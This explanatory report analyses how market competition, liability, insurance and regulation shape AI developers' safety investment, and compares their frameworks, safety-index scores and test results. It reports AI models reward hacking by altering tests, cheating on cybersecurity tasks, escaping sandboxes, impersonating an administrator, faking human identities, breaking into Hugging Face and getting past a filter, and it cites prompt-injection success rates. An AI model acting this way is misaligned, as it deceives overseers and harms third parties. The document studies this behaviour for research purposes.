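The last safeguard removes a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, so its expected benefit is $100 million. A developer worth $500 billion can't lose more than $500 billion, so preventing the disaster is worth only $5 million to it. It therefore skips the safeguard that would do the most good. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when its assets wouldn't cover the damage it might cause. Even the $5 million assumes a court could establish who was responsible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed or hard to trace.

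Trout's review of the economic literature supports this ranking. Liability improves safety less for customers than for third parties, because the market already gives companies some reason to protect customers.

### Competition for customers

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a market in which several firms build products on one provider's AI model. Its example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice. The provider trains the model for safety and negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency can then train the model further on its own data before competing for customers. Errors cost the agencies money through fines or lost reputation but don't directly cost the provider anything.

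An agency with fewer errors has lower costs, so it can take sales from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the agency but not for the industry. The agencies therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. By Tsoy's formulas, if there are five firms with moderately similar products, and doubling the safety data halves the cost of errors, each firm's model gets about 53% more safety data than the industry optimum. (This assumes that the firms do some of the training themselves.)

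More competition can still mean less safety. With two firms, the excess over the industry optimum is only 15%, but each firm's model gets about 21% more safety data than with five. A firm with more rivals sells less, so it saves less by making each sale safer. The total can rise again when there are very many firms, because the provider's training then benefits so many of them that doing all of it is profitable for the provider.

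The provider may invest too little because its fees capture only part of the value of its safety training. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription and gathers data that is moderately useful to the agencies. It gathers only a quarter as much safety data as would maximise industry profit. As long as the agencies do further training, they make up the difference, so the shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe. If they do none, the provider's choice determines the final level of safety, which may be above or below the industry optimum.

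Frontier developers correspond to the provider in Tsoy's main model, which has only one provider. We therefore can't use it to predict how safe AI models become when Anthropic and OpenAI compete to supply the same agencies. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that more training data reduces. The result applies to harms that cost a firm money, many of which customers are likely to notice.

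For such harms, near-equal capability could help, because a customer choosing between two models that can do the same work gives up little by picking the safer one. Trout cites research in which firms with very similar products compete so hard on safety that they take more care than is efficient. In Tsoy's formulas, however, as products become more similar, safety investment first falls, because profits shrink, and then recovers only partly.

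Trout also points out that competition can discourage safety research that has a large upfront cost. A company with more customers recovers the cost more easily, as it would with improvements to a car factory. Five developers that split a market might therefore all skip research that a single developer would have paid for, unless they shared the cost.

### Prices as a check on AI agents

Market prices could also affect how AI systems behave inside the firms that use them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models AI agents that can divert computing capacity from the work their owners want. A software agent, for example, might use that capacity to pass a performance test without writing good software. In the model, the agent values both the firm's profit and its own test score.

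If agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI work to combine with labour, so they hire less and wages fall. Each remaining unit of useful AI work then becomes more profitable, which gives agents a reason to stop diverting capacity.

However, Pinter assumes that diversion also raises the risk of an economy-wide loss, which would reduce firms' profits but leave the agents' test scores unchanged. The more likely this loss is, the less an agent gains from useful work. In one numerical example, agents in the same economy could divert about 3% of capacity or about 87%, depending on what they expect other agents to do. Pinter also asked AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied diversion of only 1% to 7%, but these guesses are weak evidence about real firms.

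Firms can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad work. If every firm does more of this, useful production and wages rise, so useful AI work becomes less profitable and agents have more reason to divert capacity again. More verification alone therefore doesn't always make people better off. But people benefit if all firms together move a little spending from AI capacity to verification, because this lowers the common risk without reducing useful output. A single firm has too little incentive to make this change because it treats the common risk as fixed.

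Pinter suggests that firms' ability to switch to models less prone to diversion could add another form of discipline, but he doesn't model competition between AI developers and leaves the idea to future work. Switching would reward developers for safety their customers can observe, but it wouldn't make those customers take into account the losses they impose on everyone else.

### When a weak rule backfires

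Regulation can strengthen these incentives, but it can also let a developer leave safety work to its customers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it for one field. Each pays for its own safety work, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where the two have equal costs and split the revenue equally.

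| Minimum safety required | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.49 can do harm even though the product already reaches 0.50. Because the specialist has to reach 0.49 regardless, the developer can stop spending on safety, which leaves the specialist to do all the safety work for almost no profit.

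Each company gets half of the revenue from its safety work but pays the full cost, so without a rule both do too little. When a binding minimum safety standard covers both companies, each knows the other will do its part, safety doubles, and both earn more. This may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies share the revenue, some weak rule that applies only to the specialist backfires, but the proof depends on how costs rise in their model. Tsoy finds no such effect. He says the results differ because Laufer and colleagues use a simpler cost function and don't directly model competition between specialists or the bargaining process.

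### Buyers who can't see safety

Customers can reward only the safety they can see. Suppose a careful developer spends $5 more per customer on safety than a careless one, and each customer would value the improvement at $8. If customers can see the improvement, the developer can charge up to $8 more and gain up to $3 per customer. If they can't, both developers' models sell at the same price, and the careful developer would earn $5 more per customer by dropping the precaution, even though customers would have paid for it.

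Customers often can't judge how safe the AI models they use are. Askell and colleagues compare them to airline passengers, who can't inspect aviation software. Customers can wait to see which models cause accidents, but they and others are exposed in the meantime, and some accidents are irreversible. Developers may also be overconfident about their own models and spend too little on safety.

Reputation partly makes up for missing information, since a developer that hides a danger may lose customers when the danger becomes known. Trout reports that this works less well with more competitors. Developers can also share a reputation. If an accident would cost each of five developers $10 billion in lost business, the company responsible counts only its own loss and ignores the $40 billion lost by the other four.

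An audit can help because an outsider inspects what customers can't. In the example above, an audit that costs less than $3 per customer would pay for itself. Published tests let customers compare models, but developers may then work only on what the tests measure. Neither audits nor tests do much to protect people who aren't customers. An audit might show that a model could help someone attack a power grid, but a customer who only wants it to write invoices has little reason to pay more for a model that couldn't.

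Mandatory insurance can give a company a financial reason to prevent harm to third parties that it couldn't afford to compensate. Suppose a start-up with $100 million faces a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, but the start-up's expected loss is only $1 million, because it can't lose more than the $100 million it has. If a $3 million safeguard halves the chance, it prevents $5 million of expected damage but saves the start-up only $500,000, so the start-up doesn't buy it. If the law requires the start-up to insure the full $1 billion, and the insurer charges the expected damage, the safeguard cuts the premium from $10 million to $5 million and is worth buying.

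The start-up wouldn't choose this insurance voluntarily, because it would pay $10 million to avoid an expected loss of $1 million. Trout therefore thinks a legal requirement is necessary. He cites evidence from environmental law that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes, including a study of drilling companies by Judson Boomhower.

Insurance can also make companies less careful, since somebody else pays for the damage. Insurers counter this by making companies bear part of each loss, monitoring them or refusing cover. But they don't always do this well, and they sometimes charge too little to win business. For AI, Trout favours an insurer that specialises in catastrophic risks, ideally owned by the developers it covers. He works for an AI insurance business, though he says it didn't fund the research. His proposal could cover very large accidents, but no insurer could pay for a disaster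 that destroyed much of the economy.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that one company can raise the standard for its competitors. Its statement of purpose and values, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, describes a race to the top in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems". The statement says the market agrees that safety is important, but gives no evidence.

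Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was meant to start a race among developers to improve safety. Anthropic (2026) said in February that when it announced the policy in 2023, it hoped other developers would introduce similar ones, which could then become voluntary standards or inform laws. For competition to spread a safety practice, one company has to adopt it, staff and customers have to come to expect it, and rivals have to copy it to avoid losing those staff and customers.

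The process can fail at the start if a safety practice costs too much. Anthropic reports that its safeguards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons were affordable, but says safeguards for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

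Customers may not notice or care if a company adopts a safety practice. Staff can judge better because they see from the inside how the company works. Askell and colleagues note that employees of technology companies have shown they care about the social effects of what they build. But if the most safety-minded researchers all move to one company, the other companies lose the people most likely to demand change. Competition for staff could then make companies less alike in safety.

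Rivals may copy the visible part of a practice, such as a published document, without the expensive work behind it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, but that doesn't show how much safety work each framework led to. Companies can also follow one another in weakening their commitments. In the February revision of its framework, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, welcomed the honesty about constraints but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

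A voluntary practice can have an effect even if not every rival copies it. *Responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hope that, with enough political will, governments would treat companies' voluntary practices as a minimum for regulation. Anthropic says its policy helped inform early rules, and that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require published frameworks. Once a law binds every developer, however, competition alone no longer explains why they follow the practice.

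Anthropic also hoped that its capability thresholds would persuade others of the danger, but it now says they were more ambiguous than expected. Because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic could not make a strong case that the risk was low. Passing those tests was also not enough to prove that the risk was high. A developer in that position can still take precautions, but it has only weak evidence to persuade its rivals to do the same.

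### Why safety levels may stay apart

Even if customers can see safety perfectly, competing companies may offer different amounts of it. Avner Shaked and John Sutton showed in *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (1982) that firms may choose different levels of quality to avoid the price war between sellers of identical products. The firm with the better product can charge more to customers who care about quality, while the other sells cheaply to the rest.

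This example applies the idea to safety, using invented numbers. Customers value each point of safety at anything from $0 to $100, with all values equally common. One developer sells a cautious model with 7 points of safety, and its rival sells a permissive one. Safety costs nothing to provide, so only its effect on prices matters. The table shows what happens as the permissive model becomes safer.

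| Safety of the permissive model | Price of the cautious model | Price of the permissive model | Cautious developer's profit per 1,000 potential customers | Permissive developer's profit per 1,000 potential customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $175 | $50 | $102,100 | $14,600 |
| 6 | $64 | $27 | $40,500 | $8,700 |
| 7 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The permissive developer earns more with 4 points of safety than with 6 or 7, even though extra safety would cost it nothing. If safety were expensive, the developer would have even less reason to catch up.

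A bank or hospital might pay more for a cautious, audited model, while a hobbyist chooses a cheaper one with fewer checks. Some customers would prefer the permissive model even at the same price, because it refuses fewer requests. Some of the extra requests it accepts are harmless, but others, such as requests for help breaking into a computer, would hurt third parties. Its developer then earns money by omitting a safeguard that would protect other people.

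Near-equal capability could strengthen this tendency. Developers whose models can do the same things need to differ in some other way to avoid a price war, and they could differ in safety. They could instead specialise in different kinds of work or offer different terms of service, while having similar levels of safety.

The example also shows a problem with the race to the top. When the permissive model improves from 4 points to 6, its developer loses about 40% of its profit, and the cautious developer loses about 60%. A company that sells safety as its advantage therefore earns less if its rivals copy it.

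## How close developers are in safety

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish broadly similar safety practices, and all three have loosened earlier commitments. Most other developers publish less, including some whose models are nearly as capable. The models' behaviour varies more than the published practices do, and the companies' ranking changes from test to test.

### How safety frameworks spread

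Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed in December, Google DeepMind's framework in May 2024, and Meta's and xAI's in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, covers nine developers. Four of them (DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral) still had no published framework in June 2026.

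Developers seem to have copied the first safety frameworks from one another, but coordination played a larger part in the later ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI already had theirs, and Google DeepMind had published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta and xAI published theirs in the month of the deadline, so the promise probably influenced them. Mistral and Z.ai also signed, but neither has published one.

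Companies sometimes count work they had already done toward a joint promise. Before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) listed its 2023 framework in an update on its commitments from the Seoul summit and the earlier one at Bletchley Park. The framework predated the Seoul commitments by five months.

The five published frameworks also have similar weaknesses. The institute's reviewers found that few thresholds are quantitative, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The frameworks often leave unclear who can stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in 2025, a safety group makes recommendations that the company's leadership can approve or reject, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The reviewers couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement, and they found no defined decision-maker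 in xAI's framework.

### How developers loosened their commitments

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause about less careful competitors. If one of them "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", the company wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so:

- It must first check thoroughly that the risks really have changed.
- It must tell the public about the adjustment.
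- It must conclude that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- Its own safeguards must remain "more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. It would let a drop in safety spread from one developer to others, though none could go below the first developer's level. Suppose five developers each have safeguards worth 80 points, and one of them releases a model with safeguards worth 30. If the other four had the same clause, they could all go down to 31. In the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, each team gains by going below its rival's safety level, so safety can fall much further.

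The third condition is meant to prevent such a drop, but it may be easy to satisfy. If a competitor's model already gives dangerous help to anyone who asks, a second model that does the same may seem to add little risk. Four other developers could each reason this way. Repairing the first model's safeguards might then have little benefit, because attackers could use the other four models.

Anthropic's change went further. Its original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models were growing too fast for it to carry out the required safety procedures, according to PC Gamer. In earlier versions, Anthropic had also warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, no longer contains the pledge to pause. Anthropic writes of its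 industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", but in an appendix it makes commitments for cases "where we can be confident that other relevant AI developers are doing the same".

| Capability of the model | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its current protections or improve them | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams are not much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
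| Helps expert teams make new and far worse weapons | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses | Make the same case for well-funded attackers too |
| Could double the pace of AI progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, research better security, and get an outside review | Make the same case for users backed by major states and for the company's own insiders |

The difference between the last two columns roughly shows how much safety Anthropic thinks a developer can't promise by itself. The company expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row but gives no guarantee in the last row.

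Anthropic's main reason for loosening its policy is that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it acted on what it expected competitors to do. GovAI describes a second reason that has less to do with competition. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it.

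In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. The July revision of its policy still includes the appendix on competitors.

The institute's reviewers concluded that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backed away from its own. They wrote that, for all the developers, "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". So these developers' commitments to pause have weakened even as their frameworks have become longer and more detailed.

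The developers loosened their commitments with one another in mind, and several say they would prefer joint restraint, which is partial evidence of a race to the bottom. But a promise to pause requires nothing of a company until it has to keep it, so dropping one doesn't show that safety effort fell in 2026. The effect would come later, if models became dangerous faster than safeguards improved.

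The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. But they didn't all settle on the same limits. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

### The AI Safety Index

The institute's index scores each company on the American grade scale, where an A is 4, a C is 2 and an F is 0.

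| Company | Score, summer 2026 | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not included |

OpenAI's apparent decline may mean very little. Its score was 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+, and the institute's own text still lists its grade as a C+.

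The top three developers are within 0.65 points of each other on safety, and the whole field spans 2.33 points. Google DeepMind leads Meta by 0.69 points, more than the spread of the top three. The safety ranking also differs from the capability rankings. xAI had the second-highest rating on Arena in March 2026 but fails on safety.

The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since November 2024, and no winter 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December. The two most recent editions suggest that companies' safety scores have spread out. If the winter 2025 edition used the same grade boundaries as the summer 2026 edition, all eight companies scored at least 0.7 and less than 2.7 that winter, so they were less than 2 points apart. In summer 2026, the highest and lowest scores among the same eight were 2.19 points apart. Most of the change was at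 the bottom, where DeepSeek lost at least 0.53 points and xAI at least 0.35. The letter grades are too coarse to show whether the top three moved closer together.

Changes to the index could explain part of this. The summer edition added two indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, to the existing 35. Both belong to Current Harms, one of six equally weighted domains. For that domain alone to lower DeepSeek's overall score by 0.53, its score there would have had to drop by about 3.2 points, roughly from an A to a D−. That is hard to believe, so something else must have changed too. For xAI, the necessary drop is 2.1 points, and the new indicators may explain much more of its decline. Reviewers criticised the company over reports that people used its Grok model to make sexual images of others, including minors.

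Seven experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June. Each graded the domains closest to their field and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. The standards are absolute, so every company could get an A.

The index partly measures openness. The institute sent the companies a survey, and the five that answered have the five highest scores. Answering is one of the indicators, and xAI did not answer for the first time since the first edition. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A careful developer could still decline to sign it. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report, and that it can't assess how well they protect their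 models' parameters because they rarely disclose this.

Some reviewers are also prominent critics of the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, wrote that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His description goes further than OpenAI's clause, which allows an adjustment only if it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. Averaging over several reviewers limits the effect of any one reviewer's view, but it doesn't help if most of them share that view.

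One reviewer thought the differences among the top companies were misleading, because companies advertise their products as safer when they barely differ on the largest risks. The grades for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human ability, support this. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed.

The companies also leave out the same work. None of the nine ran a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. Almost none let outsiders independently review their safety evaluations. Only OpenAI said how its external tests related to its internal use of a model, and it said it finished the tests only after a period of broad internal use. These shared omissions are some of the clearest evidence that developers have converged on a low level of safety, at least in the practices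 that take the most time.

### The same tests on different models

Most published safety figures for AI models come from the models' developers, who choose their own tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in late 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, applies the same tests to many developers' models. One measures reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get credit for a task it hasn't done, for example by changing the test its program is supposed to pass. The table shows how often models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

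| Developer | Share of runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 1.1% (GPT-6.2 Sol) |
| Anthropic | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Google DeepMind | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon), 18.6% (Gemini 4 Hydrogen), 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| xAI | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

Google's models differ from one another in how safely they behave by more than OpenAI's best model differs from xAI's. Gray Swan dates its reports on Neon and Hydrogen only six days apart. A developer therefore doesn't have a single level of safe behaviour, and a ranking of companies depends on which models it includes.

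How close developers are in safety also depends on the test. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best against these attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Attackers given 15 tries succeeded against them 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively, and Anthropic's models were close behind. The rate was 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for an open-weight Nvidia model. Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate.

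Small differences in these rates can matter because attackers rarely stop after one try. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get more than twenty models to misbehave. They succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the least resistant. If attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 6% chance of succeeding at least once against the most resistant model and a 91% chance against the least resistant.

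Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of its 17 tests with Nvidia, but there is no obvious sign that it favoured Nvidia, whose model did worst on prompt injection. However, Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's model did best on reward hacking. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check. A test by an unconnected group would help verify them.

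The research nonprofit FAR.AI found in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that protection against serious misuse varied more than a hundredfold among four developers' models tested under identical conditions.

Other tests suggest that the tendency to cheat is common across models, though its strength varies. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on the same 23 cybersecurity tasks. All but one cheated at least once, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though a stricter prompt increased cheating in four models. Each model did each task only once per set of instructions, so a single run changes a model's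 rate by more than 4 percentage points. The study is therefore better evidence about models in general than about which developer's models cheat most.

### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Models also took unauthorised actions outside their tests in 2026. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, counted three major incidents by early September in which AI agents escaped a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them. In one, OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work on tasks together. They imitated an administrator's username by replacing one Latin letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before it became public. In another incident, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing deceived people with fake human identities they had created.

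The largest known incident took place in July, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. The *AI Safety Index* also mentions an Alibaba incident in which a model acted without permission, which its reviewers thought the company had handled properly.

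The number of known incidents is a poor measure of which developer is safer. Suppose one company's agents do a million tasks and cause one incident per 100,000, and the company finds and reports 80% of them. A second company's agents do 200,000 tasks and cause five incidents per 100,000, and it reports 10%. Each company has ten incidents, but the first reports eight and the second reports one, even though the first company's agents cause incidents at one-fifth the rate. OpenAI and Anthropic run far more agents than most developers, and under more scrutiny, which would tend to raise their number of known incidents.

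Similar technology could cause similar incidents at several companies. Developers train agents by rewarding high scores, and an agent that learns to pursue the score can also learn to get around restrictions. METR thought the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Faulty tests are another possible cause, as in Anthropic's case. If several developers used the same contractor to build their tests, one mistake could cause incidents at all of them and make them look more alike than they are.

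Comparing models in the same environment helps separate these explanations. If faulty tests were the only cause, models in the same test would misbehave about equally often. In Gray Swan's tests, misbehavior rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so how developers train their models must matter a lot. Having several testers run the same model in environments they built separately would show how much the environment matters.

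### Pauses, pledges and the White House accord

Developers slowed some of their work in 2026 and made several promises. The table sorts these events by their most likely cause.

| Event | What seems to have prompted it | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI restrict access to new models, June and July | The US government | Law or government pressure |
| OpenAI pauses part of its training for two weeks, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Response to its own accident |
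| Anthropic halts outside cyber tests and pauses riskier training for several weeks, August | Its own break-ins, and perhaps OpenAI's | Response to an accident |
| Anthropic promises access for outside evaluators, 12 September | Its own decision | Independent choice |
| OpenAI makes the same promise | Anthropic's promise | Copying |
| OpenAI pauses more training, September | An agent that got past an internet filter | Response to its own accident |
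| Six companies sign the White House accord, 29 September | Negotiation with the government | Coordination |

The government's role is clearest in the first case. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the US government's request. The government had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their cyber capabilities. Someone who looked only at the release dates might think the two companies had become cautious together.

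The training pauses mostly followed accidents, and none clearly matches the pacing model, in which a leader waits because it is ahead. They were also short. At the recent rate of 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index, two weeks without any progress would set a developer back about half a point, and the six-week delay that Anthropic chose later in the year would set it back about 1.6 points. These delays show that companies will accept small setbacks, but not whether one would give up a lead.

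In his September essay, Amodei asked for outside evaluators with "employee-like access", common safety standards and international coordination on the pace of progress. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the idea of outside evaluators great and wrote that "we will do the same", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*. Altman's promise was more like matching a competitor's offer than forming a cartel, which is what critics called the informal agreement.

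Matching that promise was easy because an evaluator inside the company doesn't stop it from training its next model. Pledges to slow down have been much more conditional. According to the *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of a pause earlier in 2026, within days of each other. A pause would require well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under identical, verifiable terms. The proposals didn't define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

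*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company has already promised to stop competing with another project, and to help it instead, if that project is safety-conscious and comes close to AGI first. The promise sets no other conditions for that project.

So far, little evidence suggests that the September call slowed the industry. International Business Times lists several launches in early October, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's worldwide rollout of a GPT-6 interface for ChatGPT. Haiku is a small, cheap model, so selling it is compatible with slowing progress at the frontier. The top score on Epoch's index, which is better evidence, rose by 8 points between September and November, several times faster than the recent trend. But developers had probably done much of the work on the November models before the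 call, so any slowdown would show up only in 2027.

The White House accord is a weak form of coordination. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised outside audits, so if they let auditors in next year, it will be hard to tell whether they are keeping to the accord or to their earlier promises.

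### Why the cause is hard to establish

Several explanations now predict that developers will publish safety frameworks. Those that signed the Seoul commitments, sell in Europe and operate in California have at least three reasons to do so, even if customers and competitors don't care. The European code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, and California's law on frontier AI took effect in January 2026. The *AI Safety Index* notes that five companies published and updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Companies can also act before a law exists because they expect one or want to shape it.

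Shared tests can make developers more alike in safety even if they haven't agreed to be equally safe. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a large public contest to hijack AI agents, which its AI centre studied with Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and several frontier developers. If the developers all train their models against the attacks such a contest reveals, their models will improve on the same weaknesses. They would then be converging through joint work, while still competing for customers.

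A standard way to isolate the effect of a law is to compare companies it covers with companies it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. This method underestimates the effect if the second group copies the first. Suppose both groups score 40 for safety, and a law raises the first group to 60. If the second group copies half of the improvement, it rises to 50. The comparison would then show an effect of 10 points, although the law added 20 to the first group and 10 to the second. The comparison is also difficult because the developers outside a law's reach are often Chinese companies, which have their own rules and different customers.

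Comparing documents within one company avoids some of these problems. Anthropic writes that it uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also seems to exist mainly for legal reasons. It defines loss of control partly as conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, which closely follows the wording of California's law. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had given less weight in its 2025 framework. Legal requirements are the most likely reason for that change. Actions that go beyond a company's legal duties and joint promises are better evidence of the effects of competition or the company's own convictions.

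The rate at which models cheat is also useful because no law or joint commitment limits it. Customers want a low rate, since a model that fakes its results is a worse product. If competition alone made developers equally safe, cheating rates should be among the first measures to converge. In November 2026, the rates for the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within about 7 percentage points of one another, while xAI's best model cheated in half of its runs. Repeating the test on each company's next few models would show whether developers with higher rates catch up.

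OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors also makes one kind of race to the bottom easier to detect. The company promised to announce any adjustment to its safeguards under the clause, so outsiders could check what a competitor had released beforehand and whether other developers then lowered their safeguards.

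## Safety under competition in other industries

In AI, the effect of competition on safety is hard to separate from the effects of laws and joint promises. Economists have been better able to isolate it in older industries, where some areas or sectors got more competition than others. Competition lowered safety in some of these industries and raised it in others, depending largely on what paying customers wanted and what they could see.

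### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars. Private garages do the tests at a price the state sets, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The owner wants the car to pass, but the pollution mostly harms other people. The garage has a reason to please the owner, who may bring it repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

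In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages and other testing stations from 2007 to 2010. After adjusting for area and for each car's model, age and mileage, they found that a station's pass rate was about 0.09 percentage points higher for each additional station within 0.2 miles. Only about 7% of cars failed, so this difference amounts to passing roughly one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

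Several comparisons suggest that stations were cheating to keep customers:

- Stations that tested only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, were no more lenient when they had neighbours.
- Mechanics can hide a fault by erasing the codes that a car's computer has stored. The rules made this easier for model years 1996 to 2000. For those cars, each competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points, but it made almost no difference for newer ones.
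- Competition had no clear effect on the pass rate of luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch.

Bennett and colleagues write that new stations lead the race to the bottom, but their figures are more mixed. With no competitors nearby, a new station had a pass rate 0.96 percentage points lower than an established one. Each nearby competitor narrowed that gap by 0.22 points, so new stations were more lenient only if they had at least five competitors nearby, and the average number was 1.6.

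Competition also explains only a small part of the cheating. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that stations fraudulently passed 20% to 50% of the cars that should have failed an older type of test. Stations cheated partly because the state rarely punished them. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

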